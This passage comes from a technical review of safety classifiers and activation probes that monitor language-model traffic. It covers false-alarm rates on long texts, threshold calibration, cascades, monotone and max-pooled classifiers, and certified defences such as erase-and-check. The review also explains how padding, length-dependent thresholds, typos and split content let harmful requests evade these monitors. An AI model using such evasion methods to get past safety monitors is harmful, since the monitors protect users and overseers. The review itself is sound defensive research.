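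P(false alarm) ≤ np

For 400 chunks and a p of 0.1%, this gives an upper limit of 40%. To guarantee a rate of 0.1% for the whole text, the operator needs a p of 0.1% / 400, or 0.00025%, which is one false alarm in 400,000 benign chunks. Such a low rate is difficult even to measure, because an operator would need about four million benign chunks, or a billion words, to see ten false alarms.

### Why false alarms cluster

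In practice, errors on chunks of the same text are correlated. A manual on network security contains alarming terms on most of its pages, while a cookbook contains almost none.

Suppose 1% of benign texts are security manuals, and the classifier flags 10% of their chunks but no chunks of other texts. The average false alarm rate per chunk is then 0.1%. If each text has 400 chunks, the classifier flags practically every manual and no other text, so the false alarm rate per text is 1%, compared with 33% if false alarms were independent across chunks. If all chunks of a text always got identical scores, the rate per text would be only 0.1%. With a per-chunk rate of p and n chunks per text, the rate per text lies between p and np, and it is closer to p when the false alarms are concentrated in a few texts.

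Chen and colleagues' chunking results fit this pattern. With 256-word chunks, their guards flagged 14.2% of benign texts with one chunk and 27.8% of those with 16. If each added chunk carried the same independent risk of a false alarm, the guards would have flagged about 80% of texts with 128 chunks, but they flagged 45.4%. Averaging could explain part of the gap, because the figures combine six guards, some of which raise false alarms much more readily than others.

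Clustering makes the overall rate more tolerable, but it also gives most of the false alarms to the same people, which a low average rate can hide. In the example, someone who writes security manuals would trigger a false alarm with nearly every long document.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also recall. Suppose the scores of benign and harmful chunks follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are five standard deviations apart. A threshold 3.1 standard deviations above the benign average flags 0.1% of benign chunks and 97% of harmful ones. To flag only 0.00025% of benign chunks, the operator has to raise the threshold to 4.6 standard deviations, which reduces recall to 67%.

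Raising the threshold to limit false alarms on long texts loses some of the recall that max pooling preserves. If the same threshold applies to texts of every length, short harmful texts also become easier to miss.

Recall falls slowly as texts get longer. For 4,000 chunks, the threshold would have to rise by another half standard deviation, which would reduce recall to about 49%. Real benign scores may include more outliers than a bell curve does, and then the threshold would have to rise further. Recall would fall less for a classifier that separated harmful and benign chunks more clearly.

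### Calibrating on whole sessions

The formulas give only a range for the false alarm rate on real texts, so measuring the rate directly is better. An operator can collect benign sessions (complete conversations with a model) that resemble the expected traffic, record the highest score in each, and choose the threshold that only 0.1% of those highest scores exceed. This accounts for clustering because the chunks of each session stay together.

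The overall false alarm rate depends on the mix of session lengths. If the longest 1% of sessions have a false alarm rate of 5% and the rest have a rate of 0.05%, the overall rate is still about 0.1%. A threshold chosen on short conversations will also cause more false alarms when users start sending whole code repositories. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds on validation data that contained no long prompts, which made this kind of failure more likely.

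The operator could instead set a separate threshold for each range of lengths. This would equalise the false alarm rates, but longer texts would have higher thresholds, so an attacker could pad a request to raise the threshold it faces. In the bell-curve example, a passage that scores 4 standard deviations above the benign average would trigger a flag on its own but not in a text of 400 chunks. This weakness is milder than dilution under mean pooling, because the threshold rises slowly with length and a passage with a very high score would still exceed it.

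A single threshold avoids this weakness but concentrates false alarms on long texts. It seems the better choice when a flag only sends the text to another classifier, since a false alarm then uses some computation but doesn't directly interrupt the user. If a flag blocks the text immediately, the case for separate thresholds is stronger.

### Smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens

Unlike calibration, which changes only the threshold, smoothing averages the scores of neighbouring tokens so that benign texts contain fewer extreme values. If the random errors in token scores were independent, averaging 16 scores would reduce the typical error by a factor of four. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar errors, so the real reduction is smaller. But smoothing also weakens the signal from very short harmful passages, since four harmful tokens fill only a quarter of a 16-token window.

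Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe for Constitutional Classifiers++ (January 2026) on 16-token means. In deployment they switched to a moving average so that the software stores only one number between tokens instead of the most recent scores.

The weighting of the training error also helps to control false alarms. If z̄ₜ is the 16-token mean at token t, ℓ is the error at that position and y is the label for the whole exchange, training reduces this weighted loss:

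Loss = Σ wₜ·ℓ(y, z̄ₜ), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σₖ exp(z̄ₖ)

A position with a smoothed score of +3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The most suspicious stretch of a harmless exchange therefore dominates the loss, and training lowers its score.

Smoothing and weighting helped both separately and together. Cunningham and colleagues tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers. They set every threshold to flag 0.1% of WildChat, so the improvement came from better separating harmful exchanges from harmless ones, not from lowering the threshold.

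The researchers also tried training on the highest smoothed score so far, which is closer to how the classifier is used. This worked less well, possibly because only the highest-scoring position then affects each training step. Windows of around 16 tokens worked better than shorter or longer ones. The researchers cut the test exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so these results may not hold for prompts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

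Smoothing over 16 tokens does not remove every false alarm. He and colleagues point out that harmless scientific text still caused errors even though the earlier probes' training data included a lot of it. They averaged the eight highest windows and, to discourage isolated spikes, added a training penalty for benign exchanges whose suspicious windows have very uneven scores. Applying the penalty to harmful exchanges too made detection worse, since real evidence of harm can occur in several separate places.

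He and colleagues report a 35.55% improvement in recall over strong earlier probes that also score text as it arrives, measured at a 1% false alarm rate. The exchanges about weapons in their study averaged about 3,000 tokens, so this result, too, is evidence about fairly short texts.

### Sending flagged text to a second classifier

A two-stage system, or cascade, can tolerate many more false alarms at the first stage because a second classifier checks flagged texts before the system refuses anything. Anthropic reported in 2025 that probes work well as the first stage.

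In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a linear probe monitors every exchange and escalates those above its threshold to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges.

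This greatly relaxes the requirement on the first stage for long texts. By the np bound, a text of 400 chunks stays within a 5.5% escalation rate if the rate per chunk is at most 0.014%. If the first stage had to meet the 0.05% refusal rate on its own, the rate per chunk could be at most 0.000125%, a limit 110 times stricter.

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of an earlier published system. But the other three systems in their own study refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, so the cascade with a probe did not clearly reduce refusals. Its main advantage was that it needed only about one eighth of the computation of their previous cascade, where a small language model used as the first stage accounted for about 77% of the computation.

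Kramár and colleagues' cascade for Gemini uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the prompt passes.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the system flags the prompt without a second check.
- If the score is between the two, Gemini 2.5 Flash decides.

The best version had a lower weighted error than the 2.04% for Flash alone, at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. Kramár and colleagues report sending 8% of prompts to Flash in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, unless the prompts sent to Flash were unusually short. Sending more prompts to Flash increased the error, presumably because the probe was more reliable than Flash on prompts with very high or very low scores.

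The size of the improvement is uncertain because the error bars were wide and overlapped for most of the possible settings. The researchers also compared the settings on the test data, which could make the best one look slightly better than it is. The weighted error is a poor guide to performance on long prompts. In a long benign text, a stray span with an extreme score would cross the upper threshold and trigger a flag without any review. Anthropic's design sends such cases to the second classifier, though the probe's score still counts towards the final decision.

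A cascade can't correct the first stage's misses. If the first stage escalates a fraction r₁ of harmful texts and the second flags a fraction r₂ of those, overall recall is r₁·r₂, which can't exceed r₁. Kramár and colleagues' attention probe missed 87.88% of long attacks. If it had been the first stage at the same threshold, overall recall on those attacks would have been about 12% even with a perfect second classifier.

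Lowering the escalation threshold would not fix a first stage that uses mean pooling, because heavily padded harmful texts score almost the same as benign ones. The first stage therefore needs a pooling rule that resists dilution, even if that rule causes more false alarms.

Dilution can also affect the second stage. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55.41% of long attacks when it read whole prompts, so it could clear many attacks that the first stage had correctly escalated. Designers could reduce this risk by telling the second classifier which passage scored highest and including enough surrounding text to judge it in context.

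### The Iris Cyber Probe

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) describes the Iris Cyber Probe, which the AI company Reflection AI built to detect when its language model Beam helps with cyberattacks. The developers set the probe's threshold on whole sessions and measured both false alarms and missed detections at different lengths.

This probe learned from more than a million labelled chunks, whereas most probes learn from one label per conversation or turn. A language model first divided each training session into chunks, each a distinct request, action or explanation. A language-model judge then answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk. If the answers left it unclear whether a chunk was harmful, the chunk stayed unlabelled and served only as context. In use, the probe scores every token as it arrives, so it doesn't need chunk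 boundaries.

The probe is recurrent and carries a state of 128 numbers from one token to the next. At each token, it combines this state with a compressed version of Beam's activations, updates the state, and calculates a score. The amount of computation per token doesn't depend on the length of the session. Within each chunk, training uses a weighted loss similar to Cunningham and colleagues', with even more emphasis on the highest-scoring tokens.

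To test whether chunk labels help, the researchers trained otherwise identical probes with one label per session. They measured how well each probe ranked harmful items above benign ones at false alarm rates of up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one comparison, chunk labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.641 to 0.900. Session labels did slightly better at detecting whether a session contained any harm, scoring 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore most useful to an operator who wants to interrupt only the harmful part of a session.

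The researchers first set separate thresholds for user requests and for the model's own output, because benign scores differed between the two. They then shifted both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flagged at most 5% of benign validation sessions, or at most 1% in a stricter setting. They calibrated on sessions because a single false alarm can interrupt a whole session of legitimate work.

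The table compares the probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the researchers prompted to act as a text monitor.

| | Iris, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Iris, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks detected | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful sessions detected | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Benign test sessions flagged | 5.44% | 5.85% | 0.98% | 1.22% |
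| Benign coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% | 0.09% | 0.00% |

At the 5% setting, the probe detected 20 percentage points more of the harmful chunks than Kimi K3, but only 1.5 points more of the harmful sessions. Harmful sessions contained nearly nine harmful chunks on average, and detecting any one of them was enough to detect the session. A padded request may contain only one harmful chunk, so the chunk figures are probably a better guide to padding. A stricter threshold also reduced the probe's recall on chunks from 93.1% to 65.0%.

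The comparison somewhat favours the probe because its training labels came from the same process as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. On a separate set of short, isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models told harmful ones from benign ones better than the probe did at low false alarm rates.

The test also provides evidence that false alarms cluster. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in wholly benign sessions. The published rates imply that each flagged benign session contained about two flagged chunks on average, whereas independent errors would usually produce only one. In sessions that contained harm, the probe flagged 21.0% of the chunks labelled benign. Many of these looked harmful when the researchers read them, so some apparent false alarms may be labelling errors.

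The last row of the table comes from 3,217 benign coding sessions, the longest with 1.02 million tokens. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 18 of them (0.56%). An attention probe trained on the same chunk labels flagged 1.62%. Kimi K3 flagged only one session, but it scored whole sessions with a separately chosen threshold, so its result is not directly comparable.

The threshold that flagged 0.56% of these sessions flagged 2.48% of benign sessions from the researchers' synthetic data, 6.93% of those from deployment data, and 19.30% of those from the security company Gray Swan. The Gray Swan figure is very imprecise, but the differences show that a threshold calibrated on one kind of traffic may not work for another. Even very long coding sessions can cause few false alarms if they rarely contain anything that resembles an attack.

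The researchers also ran the probe on recorded attacks by an automated system from Gray Swan. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attacks had succeeded against Beam. With it, 0.56% succeeded without being flagged. The probe's false alarm rate on coding sessions is also 0.56%, but this is a coincidence. The attacking system got no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could adapt to it might do better.

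To measure detection by length, the researchers grouped chunks from the synthetic sessions by how many tokens came before them. Both the probes and the language models got worse at detection further into a session, although the Iris probe remained the best at every length. Only 29 sessions had at least 128,000 tokens before a scored chunk, so the estimate for that group is imprecise. The researchers caution that content differed between the groups, so length alone may not explain the decline. For example, a late chunk might be harder to judge because it depends on earlier steps. They did not vary the amount of benign text around the same harmful chunk, so they could not separate the effect of padding from differences in content.

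Few cases in the data resemble a padding attack with a long benign opening. Only 91 of the harmful synthetic and vendor-supplied sessions had more than 8,000 tokens before the first harmful chunk.

To compare false alarms, the researchers divided the benign coding sessions into six groups by length. Among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, the Iris probe flagged fewer than either the attention probe or a probe that scored each token without a recurrent state. The groups contained between 339 and 687 sessions, so one more false alarm in the smallest group would raise that group's rate by 0.3 percentage points, more than half the Iris probe's overall rate of 0.56%.

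## Classifiers whose score added text cannot lower

In tests, the defences described so far make padding less effective. For a few classifiers, there is a proof that no added text can lower the harm score. The proofs are short, but most safeguards around language models don't meet their conditions.

### Monotone scores and non-negative weights

Suppose a classifier represents a text by a list of features, such as the number of times each word occurs. The classifier is monotone if increasing any feature never lowers the harm score. If adding text never decreases any feature, it can't lower a monotone classifier's score.

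A filter that adds up one weight per word is monotone if none of the weights is negative. Its score is

S = b + Σ wᵢ·xᵢ

where xᵢ is the count of word i, wᵢ is its weight and b is a fixed starting value. Added text changes each count from xᵢ to xᵢ′. Nothing disappears from the text, so xᵢ′ is at least xᵢ, and

S′ − S = Σ wᵢ·(xᵢ′ − xᵢ) ≥ 0

because neither factor in any term is negative. The same proof works if xᵢ only records whether the word is present. In the earlier naive Bayes example, 26 innocent words cancelled eight spam words. If the innocent words had weights of zero, the message would keep its score of +17.6 no matter how many the spammer added.

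The proof fails if the filter divides the counts by the length of the text. Neutral padding then lowers the feature values of the spam words, so the score can fall even though no weight is negative, as the average word score did in the naive Bayes example.

Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) make this point in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* about malware detectors that use the proportions of different bytes in a file. They ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious Windows programs for each detector. With a standard feature set that includes these proportions, an ordinary neural network still caught 82.0% of the programs after the attacks, and a monotone network caught 71.5%. With 40 features that are hard for an attacker to reduce, the monotone network caught them all. An ordinary network with the same 40 features also resisted every attack, though without a guarantee,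 and it was more accurate on unmodified files, with an AUROC of 0.899 against 0.690 for the monotone network.

### A spam filter without negative weights

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Fleshman, Raff and colleagues tested the non-negative constraint on two public email collections, TREC 2006 (37,822 messages) and TREC 2007 (75,419 messages), each about two-thirds spam. For each collection they trained two logistic regression filters, one unconstrained and one with no negative weights, on the presence or absence of the 10,000 most common words. Even with the constraint, training uses legitimate mail to set b, which determines how much evidence of spam the filter needs to flag a message.

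They assumed an attacker who knows every weight and adds the words whose weights are most negative. This attacker is stronger than the ones in Lowd and Meek's good word attacks, who had to guess good words or find them by querying the filter.

| Filter | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Added words that got all spam through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, unconstrained | 96.5% | 97.4% | 99.3% | 7 |
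| 2006, non-negative | 82.6% | 91.2% | 82.0% | No number works |
| 2007, unconstrained | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 4 |
| 2007, non-negative | 93.6% | 96.2% | 94.0% | No number works |

The constraint stopped the attack completely but made the filters much less accurate on ordinary mail. The miss rate rose from 0.7% to 18% on the 2006 collection and from 0.1% to 6% on the 2007 collection. If the test messages contained the same share of spam as the full collections, the published figures imply that the constrained filters also blocked about 15% of legitimate mail in 2006 and 7% in 2007, which no email provider could accept. Under the constraint, innocent words can no longer offset the few suspicious ones that a legitimate message happens to contain.

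Fleshman and colleagues also tested two malware detectors, which lost less accuracy under the constraint. One looks for short byte sequences in a file. Adding the 41 sequences most indicative of benign files got every malicious file past the unconstrained version and none past the non-negative version. The constraint lowered this detector's accuracy on unmodified files from 95.5% to 91.1%. The other detector, MalConv, is a neural network that reads raw bytes. The constraint reduced the attack's success rate from 95.4% to 0.6% and the detector's accuracy from 94.1% to 89.4%.

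The remaining 0.6% came from a difference between the proof and the software. MalConv fills short files up to a fixed length with a special symbol, which it had learned to count as slight evidence of malware. Adding content to a file replaced some of those symbols, so the attacker also removed some of that evidence. The researchers suggest forcing the symbol to carry no information.

### Running a monotone classifier alongside an ordinary one

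An operator can use both a monotone classifier and an ordinary one. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues trained a monotone malware detector on data from more than a million programs (*Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, 2018). They dropped features that attackers could easily change in both directions and replaced counts with thresholds, such as whether a program opened at least 32 files. At a false alarm rate of about 1%, the monotone detector caught 62% of malware, compared with 75% for an ordinary one. Part of that gap may come from the dropped features rather than the monotone constraint.

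They then flagged a program if either detector flagged it. In one version, the pair caught 73% of malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%. The monotone detector alone caught 56% of the malware, and an attacker can't escape those detections by adding features. The other 17% could evade detection as easily as before. Microsoft reports that it has run monotone models alongside ordinary ones in its Defender antivirus service since late 2018.

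### The highest window score

Max pooling over windows has a matching guarantee. Let g(w) be the score of window w, and suppose it depends only on the words in that window. The score of a text T is the highest score among its windows:

S(T) = max g(w), over all windows w of T

Suppose an attacker adds text to T to make T′, and every window of T still appears unchanged in T′. The windows of T′ then include all the windows of T, so the maximum score over them can't be lower, and S(T′) ≥ S(T).

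This proof holds for any g, including a guard model in which some words count as evidence that the text is harmless. Those words can lower the score of their own window but not of any other, so max pooling should reduce accuracy less than a ban on all negative weights would.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, found this for Android malware. Their detector, MalSets, uses an unconstrained network to turn each feature of an app into 200 numbers. It keeps the highest value of each number across all features and adds these values up with non-negative weights. The researchers attacked it by adding up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps, and no attack succeeded, even when the attacker knew the whole model. Its F1 was 38.4%, while earlier kinds of monotone detector reached at most 23.9%. (All the scores are low, partly because the detectors had to recognise malware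 from up to three years after their initial training data.)

Max pooling alone was not enough. When Herzog and colleagues let the final weights be negative, the classifier's F1 rose to 48.1%, but the strongest attack got about 97% of the malware it had previously detected past it. The attacker couldn't lower any of the 200 maximums, but could lower the malware score by raising those with negative weights. Herzog and colleagues also found that constraining only the last layer of an ordinary network gave no protection, because earlier layers could still cancel the evidence of malware.

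The hardest condition to meet for text is keeping the old windows unchanged. With fixed 256-word chunks, adding text at the end leaves every full chunk intact but changes a final chunk that was only partly full. Adding ten words at the beginning shifts every chunk boundary. Starting a window at every word solves this for passages of at least 256 words, because every 256-word window inside the passage reappears wherever the passage is moved.

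Ordinary chunking limits dilution but does not rule it out. A 100-word passage is shorter than a 256-word window, so every window that contains it also contains 156 words chosen by the attacker, and the proof does not show that those words cannot lower the score. To guarantee that the classifier scores the passage alone, the operator would have to score every span of up to 256 words, or about 8.2 million spans in a 32,000-word text.

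The rest of the system can also break the guarantee, which fails if the threshold rises with the length of the text, if the classifier carries notes from one chunk to the next, or if a second classifier that reads the whole text can clear a flag.

A max-pooled activation probe meets the conditions only for text added after the harmful passage, because text added before it can change the passage's token scores. A guard model that reads the whole text in effect has one window, which any added text changes. Running such a guard on both the whole text and its chunks preserves the guarantee if the system keeps every flag raised on a chunk.

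### Erase-and-check

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed an early certified defence for chatbots. They were responding to attacks that added a short string of tokens, often gibberish, to a harmful request. Their procedure, erase-and-check, tries to undo the addition:

1. Give the whole prompt to a safety classifier.
2. Delete the last token and check what remains, then delete the last two, and so on up to the last d tokens.
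3. Flag the prompt if the classifier flags any version.

If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of the versions that erase-and-check tests is the original request. As with windows, the procedure takes the worst result across all versions, so it flags the longer prompt whenever the classifier flags the original.

The certificate makes the defence easy to evaluate, because the defence's recall against any such attack is at least the classifier's recall on unmodified requests. With Llama 2 as the classifier, that recall was 92% on 520 harmful requests. DistilBERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task, caught all 120 requests in its test.

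Checking for an added ending takes d + 1 runs of the classifier. If the addition could be anywhere in a prompt of n tokens, checking takes roughly n·d runs, and for k separate additions the number grows as (n·d)ᵏ. For a 60-token prompt and a d of 20, an ending takes 21 runs and one insertion takes about 1,200.

The number of classifier runs is manageable for short additions but not for padding. The 8,000-word prompt in the opening example has 3,980 words of padding on each side of the request. If each word counts as one token, a certificate for two insertions of that size would take on the order of 10¹⁵ runs.

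Each extra version checked also adds a chance of a false alarm. Llama 2 labelled at least 97% of safe prompts correctly with up to 30 tokens deleted from the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the deletions could be anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT stayed above 98% in both cases, probably because its training data included safe prompts with parts deleted. Kumar and colleagues also caught more than 90% of attacked prompts by checking a random 30% of the versions, but this method doesn't provide a certificate.

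More recent certified methods mostly classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random parts of each copy, at a rate that can depend on the text's length, and certifies the result against a limited number of edits. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fixed structure of a prompt and randomly removes parts of the rest. It reports that the success rate of one family of attacks on Llama 3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%.

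These methods don't seem well suited to padding either. Surrounding a request with 7,960 words takes 7,960 edits, far more than erase-and-check was built to handle and probably more than a useful certificate of this kind could cover. Random deletion removes the request and the padding at the same rate, so the harmful share of the text stays about the same on average.

The certificates can also depend on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, another defence based on altered copies, assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds in practice and replaces it with a probability. Ordinary padding would break the assumption, because padding works just as well with a few misspelled words. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of such defences, notes that a certificate gives no protection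 against attacks that don't fit its assumptions.

### Typos and other changes to the harmful passage

All these guarantees compare a padded text with the same text before padding. They don't help if the classifier misses the harmful passage even without padding, and they don't apply if the attacker also changes the passage. For example, misspelling a word removes a feature that a monotone spam filter relied on and replaces it with one that may not have been in the filter's training data.

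In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how much ordinary typos affect activation probes. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to separate malicious prompts from benign ones, using about 168,000 prompts from 29 datasets. They then made small changes to each test prompt, such as hitting a neighbouring key or typing a full stop instead of a question mark. Each prompt had 3.3 changes on average, mostly near the end. In a harsher test, they put a typo in every second word. The table shows the change in recall at a 1% false alarm rate, in percentage points.

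| Probe | A few typos, mostly near the end | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token only | −12.0 | −6.9 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | −0.9 | −4.5 |
| Small neural network, mean of all tokens | −0.3 | −16.8 |
| Attention pooling | −0.5 | −3.8 |
| MultiMax | −0.5 | −3.9 |

A typo strongly changes the activations at its own position, but within about ten tokens the effect falls below 15% of its initial size. A probe that reads only the last token is therefore vulnerable to typos just before it, while the other probes also read many unaffected tokens. When typos occur throughout the passage, a plain average includes all the damaged tokens, whereas attention pooling and MultiMax can give more weight to the rest. Both still lose almost four points, so a probe that resists dilution can be weakened by changes to the passage itself.

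David and colleagues found a simple way to make the last-token probe more robust to typos. They added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, retrained the probe to read the end of that text, and discarded the added text before the model answered. With this change, a few typos lowered the probe's performance by 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 when they trained it on misspelled prompts instead. They tested the probes on only one model, and the typos were random. An attacker who chose which words to misspell could probably lower performance further.

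### Split content, false alarms and context

The guarantee for windows also doesn't help when no window scores above the threshold to begin with, as with the two sentences about room 12.

The guarantees make false alarms on long texts more likely, because adding text can't lower a benign text's score either. The section on thresholds gives the calculation for max pooling, and sums have the same problem. Suppose a filter has no negative weights, counts repeated words, and flags any text that scores above 10 points. A harmless text with one 2.2-point word in every 500 words will score 11 points at 2,500 words and be flagged. Dividing the score by length would prevent this false alarm but make the filter vulnerable to dilution again.

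A monotone classifier also can't lower a quotation's score because of the text around it. A news report that quotes a threat in full consists of the threat plus added text, so the classifier must score the report at least as high as the threat alone.
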